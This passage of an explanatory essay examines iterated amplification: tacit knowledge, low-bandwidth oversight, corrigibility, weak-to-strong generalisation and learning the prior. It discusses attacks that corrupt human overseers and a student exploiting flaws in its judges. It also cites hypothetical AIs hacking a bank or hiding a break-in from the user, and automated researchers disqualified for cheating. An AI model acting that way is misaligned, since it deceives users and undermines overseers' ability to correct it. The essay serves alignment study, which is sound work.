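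Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could in principle record H's answer to each one and replace H with the resulting lookup table. At 30 seconds a question, one person could answer about 200,000 questions in a working year, so a table of 10⁸ answers would take about 500 person-years. A table of 10³⁰ answers is impossible in practice, but the argument depends only on its being possible in principle. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. The table would contain everything H knows about phrases, but nothing that H can apply only to a whole sentence. In Saunders's view, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and an AI trained this way would learn from that rather than really learning to reason from people.

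Workers who each see only a small input may still be able to do some tasks that seem to require seeing the whole. Christiano reported playing three rounds of a game in which two people try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture. One player claims that it shows a cat because of the pointed ears, then supports this by claiming that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. Workers could then classify pictures by following the same chain of claims upwards from the pixels.

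This works for recognising cats because people can name ears, lines and angles. In the FAQ, Zhu likewise expects workers to recognise images to the extent that people have clear concepts of the features. Recognising a familiar face, Polanyi's example, is harder because people cannot name what sets the face apart.

### Why H should see less

The limits are this severe for security reasons. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn a well-meaning person against the task. Christiano calls these inputs attacks. Extra workers protect a group against chance lapses, because few people will have one at the same moment, but not against an attack, because ten copies of H who read the same persuasive argument will all be persuaded. A corrupted worker can also pass the argument on to others. Small inputs leave less room for an attack, and Christiano thought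 it would be easy to test 100 million random questions for attacks in advance.

He also tried to show that splitting a question makes it harder to hide an attack in it. Imagine asking H to name a question at random, and let μ(Q) be the probability that H names Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

so a question with a probability of one in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Christiano assumes that half the time, H picks the question by thinking of some larger question and then taking one of its subquestions at random. The subquestion "When did this event happen?" could come from "Did this event help to cause the Great Depression?", from "Was it a consequence of the Spanish flu?" and from many others. If each larger question has 16 subquestions, then a subquestion Q′ that could have come from the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on has a probability of

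μ(Q′) > (1/32) Σ μ(Qᵢ)

The subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if that question contributes less than 1/32 (one half times one sixteenth) of the sum. This requires the subquestion to leave out about log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about its source. Christiano hopes that repeated splitting will end in questions simpler than the simplest attack. He is sure this definition of complexity is not the right one and expects someone can improve on it.

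Even so, the calculation shows why security conflicts with skills that people can't explain. The safety argument holds only if workers can't guess the larger question from the part they receive, but a bilingual reader needs that larger context to choose the right words. The protection therefore depends on the loss of skill, and better ways of dividing the work can't simply remove that loss.

The protection may not be complete either. *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that workers who exchange data can probably carry out any computation that a computer can. A malicious input could then work like a program that the group runs, even if no single worker sees anything harmful. Langlois also thanked Saunders for the point that workers who see less may find it harder to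 detect such inputs. If this is right, a low-bandwidth overseer could give up much of H's skill and still be open to attack.

### What reaches the training examples

When the task is to translate a letter, a high-bandwidth H reads the French original and writes an English version, and the pair goes into the training set. H's unspoken sense of tone affects every choice of words. After thousands of these pairs, gradient updates can build the same sense of tone into the student's weights, although H never described it. Ordinary translation programs learn from sentence pairs in the same way. For this skill, distillation does avoid the tacit-knowledge objection.

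With a low-bandwidth H, the French letter is the same, but workers assemble the English version from phrases. The student receives the whole letter, just as the student in the 2018 experiments received the whole context while the splitting program did not. It therefore has all the input a bilingual reader would use, but its training target does not reflect that reader's skill. If the student happened to produce the wording a bilingual reader would prefer, any difference from the workers' version would increase the loss, and the next update would push the student back towards that version.

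A high-bandwidth H given a day can read a letter or a short story, but not a long trial record or a 20-volume history. To judge such a work as a whole, H has to rely on reports from other workers, as the low-bandwidth H does for a sentence. Training directly on H's answers can therefore pass on unspoken skill only for inputs that one person can take in within the time allowed.

Dai pressed Christiano on the resulting conflict in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. The system may be aligned if it breaks tasks down far enough, and it may perform as well as the best AI if it doesn't, but Dai saw no way for it to do both. Dai also asked whether the comparison with rival systems was fair if those systems could use people's abilities in larger pieces.

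Christiano answered that people in this case are a useful but possibly harmful source of data. The risk is much the same whether a system learns from them or only consults them, and its builders have to deal with it case by case. For translation, that means thinking about human psychology. He aimed to match certain training techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and did not promise to match everything a rival might gain by copying people. His answer therefore narrows the goal but does not show how to recover the skill. Christiano's list of problems that might "totally kill" his approach includes important parts of thinking that a system cannot safely learn whole from a person and that workers cannot safely split up.

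Saunders suggests that high-bandwidth oversight could still serve as a fallback for limited tasks and a limited time if no better method is ready. He also reports that Christiano thought other techniques might make the final distilled model secure even if H was not. In that case, H could look at whole inputs, and the examples would keep the skill.

### Understanding requests and being helpful

A system that has lost its French can still do other useful work. But in a post that won $5,000 of the prize money, Dai argued that the same loss would affect abilities every task requires. To divide a request into subquestions, H has to understand what the user means. H also has to be what Christiano calls corrigible, which Dai described roughly as helping the user while keeping the user in control. People rely partly on unspoken judgement to do both. If other workers take over pieces of this job,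 each will have less of that judgement to apply.

Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings. Dai therefore expected an impoverished overseer to take requests too literally without realising it. Being helpful requires having an idea of who the user is and knowing how to balance the request against the user's other wishes and moral views. Dai could outline this process but doubted that anyone could write out the knowledge it requires. He imagined asking an AI to make him some money and the AI hacking into his bank undetected, because it doesn't know that he would consider this wrong.

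Christiano did not count this as a failure of corrigibility, because the AI in the example is trying to help and makes a mistake that he thought a competent system would avoid. An AI that hid the break-in because it knew the user would correct it would instead be actively working against the user. He thought training could more plausibly prevent that than prevent every gap in the AI's knowledge. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against the user. He did not expect it to be good at modelling people or noticing ambiguity at first, but hoped it would improve at both as amplification proceeds.

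Dai then said that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. Both accepted that an H who sees only fragments would lose much of a person's understanding of other people. Their disagreement had narrowed to how much of that understanding a system needs to be safe.

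Zhu's FAQ presents the case that a safe AI needs little understanding of people. Even a very vague idea of people is enough to predict that a user would object to being killed or manipulated, and a system that avoids such acts and asks when in doubt can get many details wrong without causing a catastrophe. But Zhu was less confident in the discussion of Dai's post. He gave the example of founders looking for a chief executive who fits their company's culture, a quality they recognise but can hardly explain to an outsider. Christiano replied that such examples show how much implicit knowledge people have, but not that an AI must represent the world as people do to be safe.

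One of Christiano's examples shows that splitting a request safely can also be harder than it looks. H first asks, "What does the user want?", and then asks which behaviour is best according to the values described in the reply. The worker who receives the second question will look for the behaviour that best fits the description of the user's values, even where the description is wrong. If the user's objections would get in the way, the best-scoring plan may include preventing them. Christiano preferred to ask what the AI should do given that the description is only a best guess. He admitted he didn't know exactly what H should do to remain corrigible.

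One proposed remedy is to give people long training before they act as H, along with a manual that explains what can go wrong when workers break questions down. The manual could easily advise them to treat any description of the user's values as a guess, but it could convey a feel for what a particular user would mind only if its writers found a way to put that feel into words.

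## Can the distilled model know more than the system that taught it?

A student that copies its teacher perfectly gives the same answers as the teacher, so it cannot know more. In iterated amplification the limit goes further, because each teacher contains the previous student. If distillation is perfect, Distill(T) equals T, and the training step drops out of the equation for the loop:

A(0) = H

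A(1) = Amplify(H, H)

A(2) = Amplify(H, Amplify(H, H))

A(1) is H with copies of H as assistants, and A(2) is H with teams like A(1) as assistants. Continuing the substitution shows that every A(n) is a computation made up only of calls to H. The computation grows exponentially with n, although its description stays short. Christiano expects that, under simple technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point, which is a system that another round of amplification would leave unchanged. He also expects this fixed point to closely resemble HCH. If HCH cannot do a task, no number of rounds will produce a model that can. Perfect distillation saves time by replacing an enormous tree of calls to H with a single call to the model, but it adds no knowledge.

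Rohin Shah once explained the scheme without distillation. In his simplified version, each round of amplification doubles the time one person may think, so after t rounds the system answers as that person would after thinking for 2^t days. Thirteen rounds give 8,192 days, or about 22 years. Shah hoped this would be enough to match another person on any question, because the person he was talking to had lived about that long.

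### A textbook by people who don't know the subject

Shah's version lets one mind work for 22 years, whereas HCH consists of many people who each work briefly. The difference matters in an example from Christiano, where the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. H has one day and has never encountered calculus.

A person with 22 years could learn the mathematics, then the physics, and then write the book. In HCH, every copy of H stops after a day, and there may be nothing anyone could show H that would make the theory clear in that time. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies. None of them would understand the theory, yet together they would have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. One worker can check the grammar of a sentence about clocks running slow near a star, and thousands of others can check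 the algebra behind it. But judging whether the sentence will give a reader the right idea seems to require someone who understands the theory. Christiano said that this "sounds like a hard problem". He thought the most interesting obstacle to amplification was concepts slightly too complicated for any single worker to understand.

His term for what the loop can achieve is reachability. Write A⁺ for the amplified version of a model A, and X ⪰ Y if people would be at least as happy with X as with Y in any situation likely to come up. A model C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if there is a chain of models with

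A⁺ ⪰ B₁, B₁⁺ ⪰ B₂, …, Bₖ⁺ ⪰ C

Every model in the chain must be one that developers can run efficiently, such as a network with ten layers. Ideally, all such models would be reachable from one that does nothing. The definition allows a student to lose some of its teacher's ability at each step but not to gain ability in training that the teacher lacks, so it rules out a student that can write the textbook when the workers cannot.

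### Facts and conclusions

Information theory sets a limit on what the student can learn about the world. Let W be a fact about the world, X some data that depend on it, and Y anything that people or machines produce from X alone. The data-processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it, is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which X reduces the uncertainty about W.

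Suppose a patient has one of eight blood groups, all equally likely, so the uncertainty is three bits. H has seen a test result that rules out four of them, which gives H one bit. Even if the workers exchange a million messages about the case, their answers will contain at most one bit about the blood group. A student that starts from random weights and trains only on those answers will also have at most one bit. Books and measurements that H consults count as part of X, so new facts can enter the loop only from outside.

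The inequality does not restrict conclusions that follow from what H already knows. The definition of π determines its millionth digit, so in this sense someone who knows the definition has no uncertainty about the digit, even if they don't know what it is. A student could therefore become much more useful than its teacher without learning any new facts about the world.

### Fewer mistakes than the teacher

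Real students don't copy perfectly, and some departures from the teacher are improvements. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They began by proving that plain imitation is not enough. Suppose k experts share the work of answering questions, with an expert chosen at random for each one. A student with unlimited data has the lowest loss when its probabilities equal the average of the experts' probabilities:

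f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

If the student then draws its answers at random from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

The result changes if the student always gives its most probable answer, as it does at a temperature close to zero. Ten chess players might each find the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise choose equally among six blunders. A perfect imitator also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, the same network always plays the best move, as if by a vote among its teachers, because each blunder has a probability of only 10 per cent.

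Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers that learned chess from the written moves of human games on the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a very low temperature, both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of decisive positions where a weak player might blunder.

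A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers propose that this is because a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The 1500 player lacks knowledge, and a vote among people who all lack the same knowledge cannot supply it. The researchers describe the effect as removing errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

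In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate this effect from two others. They invented a world of people, places and jobs, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any one question, while the other experts' false answers were scattered over many possibilities.

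If the experts share a misconception, the most common answer is wrong. A student can still do well if people write mostly about subjects they know, since most of its examples on each subject will come from the right experts. A student may also combine facts. If one expert knows which company employs a woman and another knows which city the company is in, the student could name her employer's city, although neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that a student will do this when a general rule for linking facts is simpler than memorising every linked pair.

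A tree of workers can get all of these gains without any training. A worker can ask for the company and then for the city. Workers can also reduce random errors by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If each reply is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five replies is right 94 per cent of the time. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* calls this kind of voting "reliability amplification" and lists it among the parts of Christiano's plan.

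The loop produced this kind of gain in the small follow-up to the 2018 experiments, where the student became more reliable than its teacher. But a vote among copies of H cannot supply what every copy misses, such as the affection in a French letter when each copy reads only phrases of it.

### What a limited learner has to discover

A student may also find patterns that its teacher never used. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned which openings work and how much each piece is worth. By the usual measures of information, its network contains almost nothing new, because the rules and the training procedure are short and determine nearly everything in the network. Finzi and colleagues trace this result to the assumption that whoever reads the data has unlimited computing power, and so could derive everything about chess from the rules. A real learner can't do that and has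 to discover shortcuts.

They propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation extracts from data. A rough estimate is the area between the model's training loss curve and its final level. The area is small if the data are trivial, because the loss drops at once, and also if the data look random to the learner, because the loss never drops. A long, slow decline gives a large area and means that the model is storing a lot of structure in its weights.

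The researchers generated data from a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. They applied the rule 48 times, and a language model had to predict the last row from the first. The model quickly learned to predict perfectly under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving for a long time under a third, called rule 54.

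Applying Rule 54 repeatedly creates small patterns that are not part of the rule's definition. They travel along the row and change when they collide. A model with enough computation can ignore them and apply the rule 48 times, but a model that has to answer directly does better by learning the patterns and what happens when they meet. This takes a longer program than the rule itself, but far fewer steps.

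Distillation puts the student in much the same position. The tree can repeat H's simple steps as often as necessary, but the student has only one pass through its layers. To predict the tree's answers, the student may have to form concepts that no worker used. This lends some theoretical support to Christiano and colleagues' hope that students will learn holistic heuristics, and amplification could produce this gain without outside help.

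Something similar could happen with unspoken judgement. Finzi and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark that to predict the murderer's name at the end of a murder mystery, a model has to work out who did it from the evidence, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer before writing a word. The researchers built a simple version with random sequences of eight symbols. The program that wrote the sequences used a table giving the probability that each symbol follows each other symbol. The model saw only part of the table, so it learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself, using a method that the program did not contain.

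A student that learns H's unstated weights from choices between transit designs does much the same thing. In that limited sense, it could know more about H's criteria than H does.

Discovered structure has limits as a source of knowledge. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. The tree had already found the answers the student trained on, so a new concept can only make the student faster and perhaps let it handle cases too large for any tree developers could run. It can't reveal the patient's blood group. The textbook is harder to classify. Workers who know no calculus could calculate a planet's orbit with enough simple arithmetic, and a student that learned to predict many orbits might acquire something like an understanding of gravity. But training it to explain gravity would still require examples of good explanations,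 or a way to recognise them.

### Training on scores instead of answers

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In distillation by reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answer y to a question x, and the teacher gives it a score r. The simplest update is

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

An answer with a high positive score becomes more likely, and one with a negative score becomes less likely. In imitation, the update always raises the probability of the answer the teacher wrote.

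Suppose H can multiply but doesn't know how to find the factors of a large number. If H is asked for two factors of 8,051, it can't give the student an answer to copy. But if the student proposes 83 and 97, H can multiply them and award a point. After many such trials, the student may find factors far more quickly than H can.

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano's scheme uses imitation to get each new model started and then relies heavily on training on scores, though a common misunderstanding is that it uses imitation alone. The amplified system scores the student's actions, asks it to justify them, and occasionally examines one in great detail. For this to work, the student must be stronger than A(n) but much weaker than Amplify(H, A(n)), which the FAQ compares to "two steps forward" and "one step back". A teacher that stays well ahead of its student can see through any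 harmful plan the student makes, so the intended design depends on the student not knowing more than its teacher.

Christiano also doubted that judging is fundamentally easier than producing. Once a group of workers can evaluate arguments, it can create good ones much more easily, so he thought the difference was "probably only superficial". Unlimited workers can produce any answer they can judge, because they can list every possible answer of a given length and evaluate each one. A student that trains on scores therefore stays within the limits of HCH. In practice, the student can still go far beyond any tree that is feasible to run, since trial and error concentrates on promising answers.

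Ought moved in this direction when it shifted its research from factored cognition, in which workers split up the task of answering a question, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the task of judging an answer. Wei Dai thought this version was harder to make safe. A student that searches for high scores will also find flaws in the judging, which a student trained to imitate isn't rewarded for finding. Dai expected there to be too many kinds of flaw for the workers to rule them all out.

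For tacit knowledge, scores have a clear advantage over written answers, because people can recognise much that they cannot produce or explain. A bilingual H who reads a whole letter can tell which of two translations sounds warmer, and the student could learn from these verdicts to translate letters better than H. The advantage disappears if H may see only phrases, because the workers then can't take the letter's tone into account when they judge translations, just as they couldn't when they wrote them. Scores don't help with the textbook either, because nobody in the group can tell a good explanation of general relativity from a bad one.

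### Knowledge from before the loop

The argument from information theory assumed that the student starts with random weights. Today's students start as language models already trained on vast amounts of text, so they may contain knowledge that neither H nor any tree of workers could give them. The teacher's answers then only have to bring out this knowledge.

OpenAI researchers tested the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small, weak model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovers:

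PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has recovered half the gap between them. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
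|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20 per cent even with very weak teachers, often over 50 per cent for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40 per cent when the models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10 per cent, almost never over 20 per cent | Extra training on the texts without the labels |

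With the weakest teacher and the largest student, rewarding the student for confidence raised the typical share on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method lets the student keep an answer it is sure of even when the label contradicts it. Passing the labels through intermediate models resembles rounds of iterated amplification, but each new student was stronger because it was larger, not because anyone had amplified its teacher.

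These students beat their teachers because they copied them imperfectly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a recovered share of zero. They saw signs of this within a single pass through the data. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. In iterated amplification, long training on many answers would presumably also gradually remove the model's extra knowledge wherever it conflicts with what the workers say.

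The experiment may also have been too easy. The larger models had been trained on text in which people performed these tasks well, but knowledge beyond human ability would not appear in such text and might be harder to bring out. A model that is good at predicting people may also easily predict what a human teacher would say, including the errors. The weak teachers here were small models, whose errors may have been less natural for the students to imitate.

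By 2026, AI systems had found much better methods for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap in predicting which chat replies people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running experiments in parallel, reached 97 per cent in five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the copies' best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in checking mathematics and 47 per cent in checking code.

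The successful methods rely heavily on what the student already represents. One keeps only the training examples whose weak label agrees with the labels of similar examples, with similarity measured by the student's internal activations. Another assumes the teacher's labels may be wrong and estimates, for each example, whether to use the student's prediction instead. Wen and colleagues tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's predictions was too crude.

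Some of the automated researchers did not use the teacher. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it. On the coding task, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries as cheating, but they show that a student can outperform its teacher without learning anything from it.

### Judgement that nobody split into questions

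A model's earlier training can give it judgement as well as facts. Researchers often describe research taste, the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, as something people acquire through long practice and can hardly explain. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of it, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The model only described experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out in every run, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions.

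The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each task to reach the same result, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled about every 15 months.

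In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. By 2026, their accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing the previous score again and the best that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to use computing time to run the experiment.

No one has reported that a tree of workers produced this judgement by breaking research taste into subquestions. Jaffe and Sherburn think it may be a by-product of general improvement. Part of it is also explicit reasoning rather than intuition, since an earlier model, Opus 5.0, used its computing time more efficiently when it wrote out more reasoning between experiments.

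The benchmark favours problems where results are quick and easy to measure. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best human runs began by measuring how much results vary when nothing changes, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. The researchers found no invented component in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions.

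Models do less well when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. Most other models were close to chance. Models have no experiments to learn from in this test, and they are scored against the opinions of people whose reasons are partly unspoken.

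The derivation for perfect distillation changes if A(0) is a pretrained model M instead of a copy of H. Every later model is then a computation that calls both H and M, and HCH is no longer the limit. The workers could write the textbook on general relativity with help from M, which was trained on many books on the subject. The tacit-knowledge objection is much weaker for skills that M already has.

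But H did not teach M those skills. If a student's diagnosis differs from its teacher's, the student may have recognised a disease that the workers missed, or applied a prejudice from its earlier training. Comparing its answer with the teacher's does not show which happened, because both look like errors in imitation. Training can therefore remove both the knowledge and the prejudice, by correcting every difference, or preserve both, by letting the student keep its own opinion. Christiano's safeguard was a teacher strong enough to examine whatever the student does, so the safeguard is weaker when the student knows more than its teacher.

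## Can the missing skill be learned from outside data instead?

If workers who read only phrases can't use H's feel for French, the system might acquire one from pretraining or from data that it collects and interprets as it works. Christiano's second reply to Dai relies on the collected data. The workers give up whatever only H knows, but they learn a good policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) for using dictionaries, old translations and human experts. The system then distils what it finds into a state that it keeps between questions. Christiano argued that this state can be as expressive as anything another trained model could learn, so in principle it could include a translator's sense of tone that H never supplied.

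Suppose the workers have 10,000 French letters with professional English translations. When "mon vieux" appears in a new letter, a worker asks how translators have translated it before. Other workers count the cases and report that "old friend" is common in letters between former schoolmates and rare elsewhere. The system stores this finding and later trains a model on thousands of such findings. An H who knows no French could direct all of this.

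Saunders described a similar process with a breakable vase. A worker looks up "vase" in the system's database and finds nothing, and the system breaks the vase. After the user complains, the workers record in the database that vases are breakable. The next time, the lookup finds this entry, and the system takes more care.

Many regularities are not as easy to write down as the entry about vases. Christiano accepted that the workers would sometimes have to guess and check. For example, if you can see only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit of 20 logic gates, at some point you can only try out candidate circuits. He wanted the system to learn such patterns through a safe version of whatever mechanism ordinary trial-and-error training uses.

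### Trees of messages

A worker could not check a state made of network weights, so Christiano proposed representing facts and models of the world as large trees of messages. Each message has a head, which is a snippet of text a person can read in five seconds, and a list of arguments, which are further messages the head refers to. For example, a head might be "In situations like {x}, the user mostly cares about {y}", where x and y each stand for a large tree.

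Working with whole trees would be slow, so the system compresses them. An encoder network E turns a message m into a short code, and a decoder network D turns the code back into a message. The overseer judges how well D(E(m)) reconstructs m, and these judgements provide the loss for training both networks. A new model then works directly on the codes, which anyone can decode to check its work.

The next round combines codes into new messages and compresses those. If a message may contain at most 1,000 heads or codes, the amount of text behind a single code grows quickly:

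| Rounds of compression | Snippets behind one code, at most | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 58 days |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 158 years |

No one would read it all. To check a code, the overseer unpacks one level and uses the previous model to interpret the codes in that level. Christiano wrote that it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

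The compression can also lose tacit knowledge, because it keeps only the details that the overseer expects to matter. An overseer who doesn't notice the affection in a French letter won't object when the decoded version lacks it.

### From a cat to a pixel

Christiano's picture game, which Saunders quotes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, traces the claim that a picture shows a cat down to a single pixel. The game suggests that a tree can represent some knowledge that people normally use without words. The idea for it came from Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

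Suppose a picture has a million pixels and each claim about it rests on ten smaller ones. The claim that it shows a cat is then six steps from a single pixel. The judge follows only one path, because at each step the players point to the smaller claim they disagree about. Workers who have to classify the picture by themselves must work up from the million pixels through 111,111 larger claims. Distillation could make this fast once it works.

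The players also have the advantage of recognising the cat at a glance, and they then look for claims to support what they already know. The workers have to learn which arrangements of lines make an ear, either from H's explicit ideas about ears or from labelled pictures.

### What ordinary training already does

Dai doubted that amplification would add anything here, because without H's unspoken skill, the system's workers contribute little more than the ability to follow literal instructions. A network trained directly on the 10,000 letters would learn the same regularities without the workers. Christiano answered that amplification might produce a comprehensible model of the world. People would supply the reasoning that makes the model good, so they would understand how it came to be good, even if it included some regularities that nobody could explain.

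In another of Dai's examples, the system has to predict a property of a molecule. A network can learn to do this from measurements of other molecules. If the workers know quantum mechanics, they may split the task into the steps of a simulation, and those steps could be much harder for a student to learn than the property itself. If they don't, they would have to invent it. Christiano replied that the workers need only find whatever structure allows the directly trained network to predict the property. Dai then asked why H shouldn't just train such a network in each round and let the workers call it. Christiano agreed that the method could end up looking like that, but expected that the workers would still have to reproduce or verify most of the network's reasoning.

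When the system consults outside experts, it must again choose between showing them whole inputs and showing them fragments. If it shows a translator a whole letter, a manipulative passage could corrupt the translator, and the system would learn from the corrupted answers. But a translator who sees only phrases can't use the skill the system consulted them for. Christiano had conceded that using outside information means weighing benefits against risks, but he hoped at least to separate this problem from that of training the system. The risk of corruption is lower with old translations, because their translators read whole letters before the system existed, but a low-bandwidth H can still look at those translations only in pieces.

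### Finding the answer that was wrong

A system that learns from data also has to learn from its mistakes. Dai imagined a sentence with two possible meanings and a target language that forces the translator to choose one. One large tree of subquestions estimates how likely meaning A is, and another does the same for meaning B. The system chooses A, and the customer complains that B was correct. Any of the thousands of answers in the two trees could have caused the error.

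A tree of written answers has no gradient to show which answers to change. A programmer could debug a faulty translation program by checking whether each intermediate result sounds right, but this takes a good ear for the language, which the workers don't have.

Saunders suggested a substitute for the gradient. The workers start at the top of the tree, where they now know the right answer, and ask how each subanswer would have to change to improve the result. They then repeat the question one level down. A full pass takes about as much work as running the tree did. A worker who understands what a step is for might correct it better than a gradient would.

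Dai replied that the subanswers might all be right and the worker above might have combined them badly. Several corrections would also often explain the same wrong total. If a worker added 3 and 4 and the total should have been 9, either number could be too low by 2, or both by 1. Gradient training handles this by changing everything a little and trying again. Written answers can't always change by a little, and testing combinations soon takes a lot of computation, because ten doubtful answers that are each either right or wrong give 1,024 possibilities.

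Instead of repairing trees in this way, Christiano would add the failed translation to the database and rely on the workers to use it to make better decisions. He was wary of selecting trees by their results because that would bring back "all the normal problems with ML". His approach therefore depends on extracting a pattern from a database that no worker has time to read.

### Learning the prior

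Christiano's most developed answer is learning the prior (also known as imitative generalisation), which he proposed in 2020. It uses a search algorithm to find a description of the pattern, so no worker has to notice it.

Let D be a large set of examples (x, y), such as pictures of dogs with the names of their breeds, and let z be a text of background information. People do two things with z. They judge how plausible it is before they consider the data, which gives Prior(z). They also look at one x at a time and say how likely each label y would be if everything in z were true, which gives P_H(y | x, z). The search then looks for the text

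z* = argmax_z [ log Prior(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z) ]

where the sum runs over all the examples in D. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this expression from Bayes' rule. The probability of z given the data is proportional to Prior(z) multiplied by the probability of every label, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. So z* is the text that people would find most probable if they could learn from all of D.

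People can't answer these questions for every text the search considers, so two models learn to imitate their judgements, and people keep supplying new judgements as z changes. After the search, people use z* to label a random sample of D*, the new cases. A third model trains on these labels and then labels the rest of D*.

This detour is meant to let people decide how the lessons of D apply to new kinds of case, instead of leaving that to how a network trained only on D happens to generalize. In Christiano's scheme, the final network only has to extend people's labels from a random sample to other cases in the same collection. That keeps the average quality of its answers high but, as Christiano acknowledged, doesn't rule out a harmful answer so rare that it never appears in the sample.

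### A husky on grass

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it with an example about huskies in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. All the huskies in D are standing on snow, but some of those in D* are on grass. One possible z describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Another is the rule that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both fit D, so a network might learn the rule about white pixels and fail on the huskies on grass, whereas people find that rule absurd.

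With some invented numbers, the formula works out as follows for 20 pictures, using logarithms to base 2:

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Prior(z) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of the prior | −10.0 | −19.9 |
| Probability that people give to the right label, per picture | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the logarithms over 20 pictures | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Total score | −13.0 | −21.4 |

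The description of the dog scores about eight bits better. People who use it will recognise a husky on grass, and the final model will learn to do so from their labels.

The result depends on the number of pictures. In this example, people apply the rule about white pixels slightly more reliably than the true description, which requires them to judge whether a dog looks like a wolf. That small advantage adds up with every picture. With 200 pictures, the true description scores −40.4 and the absurd rule scores −34.7, so the absurd rule wins. (In Barnes's version, the two texts fit equally well, so the prior always decides.) A search over many texts might find a more exact description of the dog that beats both, but only if people can follow it reliably.

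### Whether people can use the text

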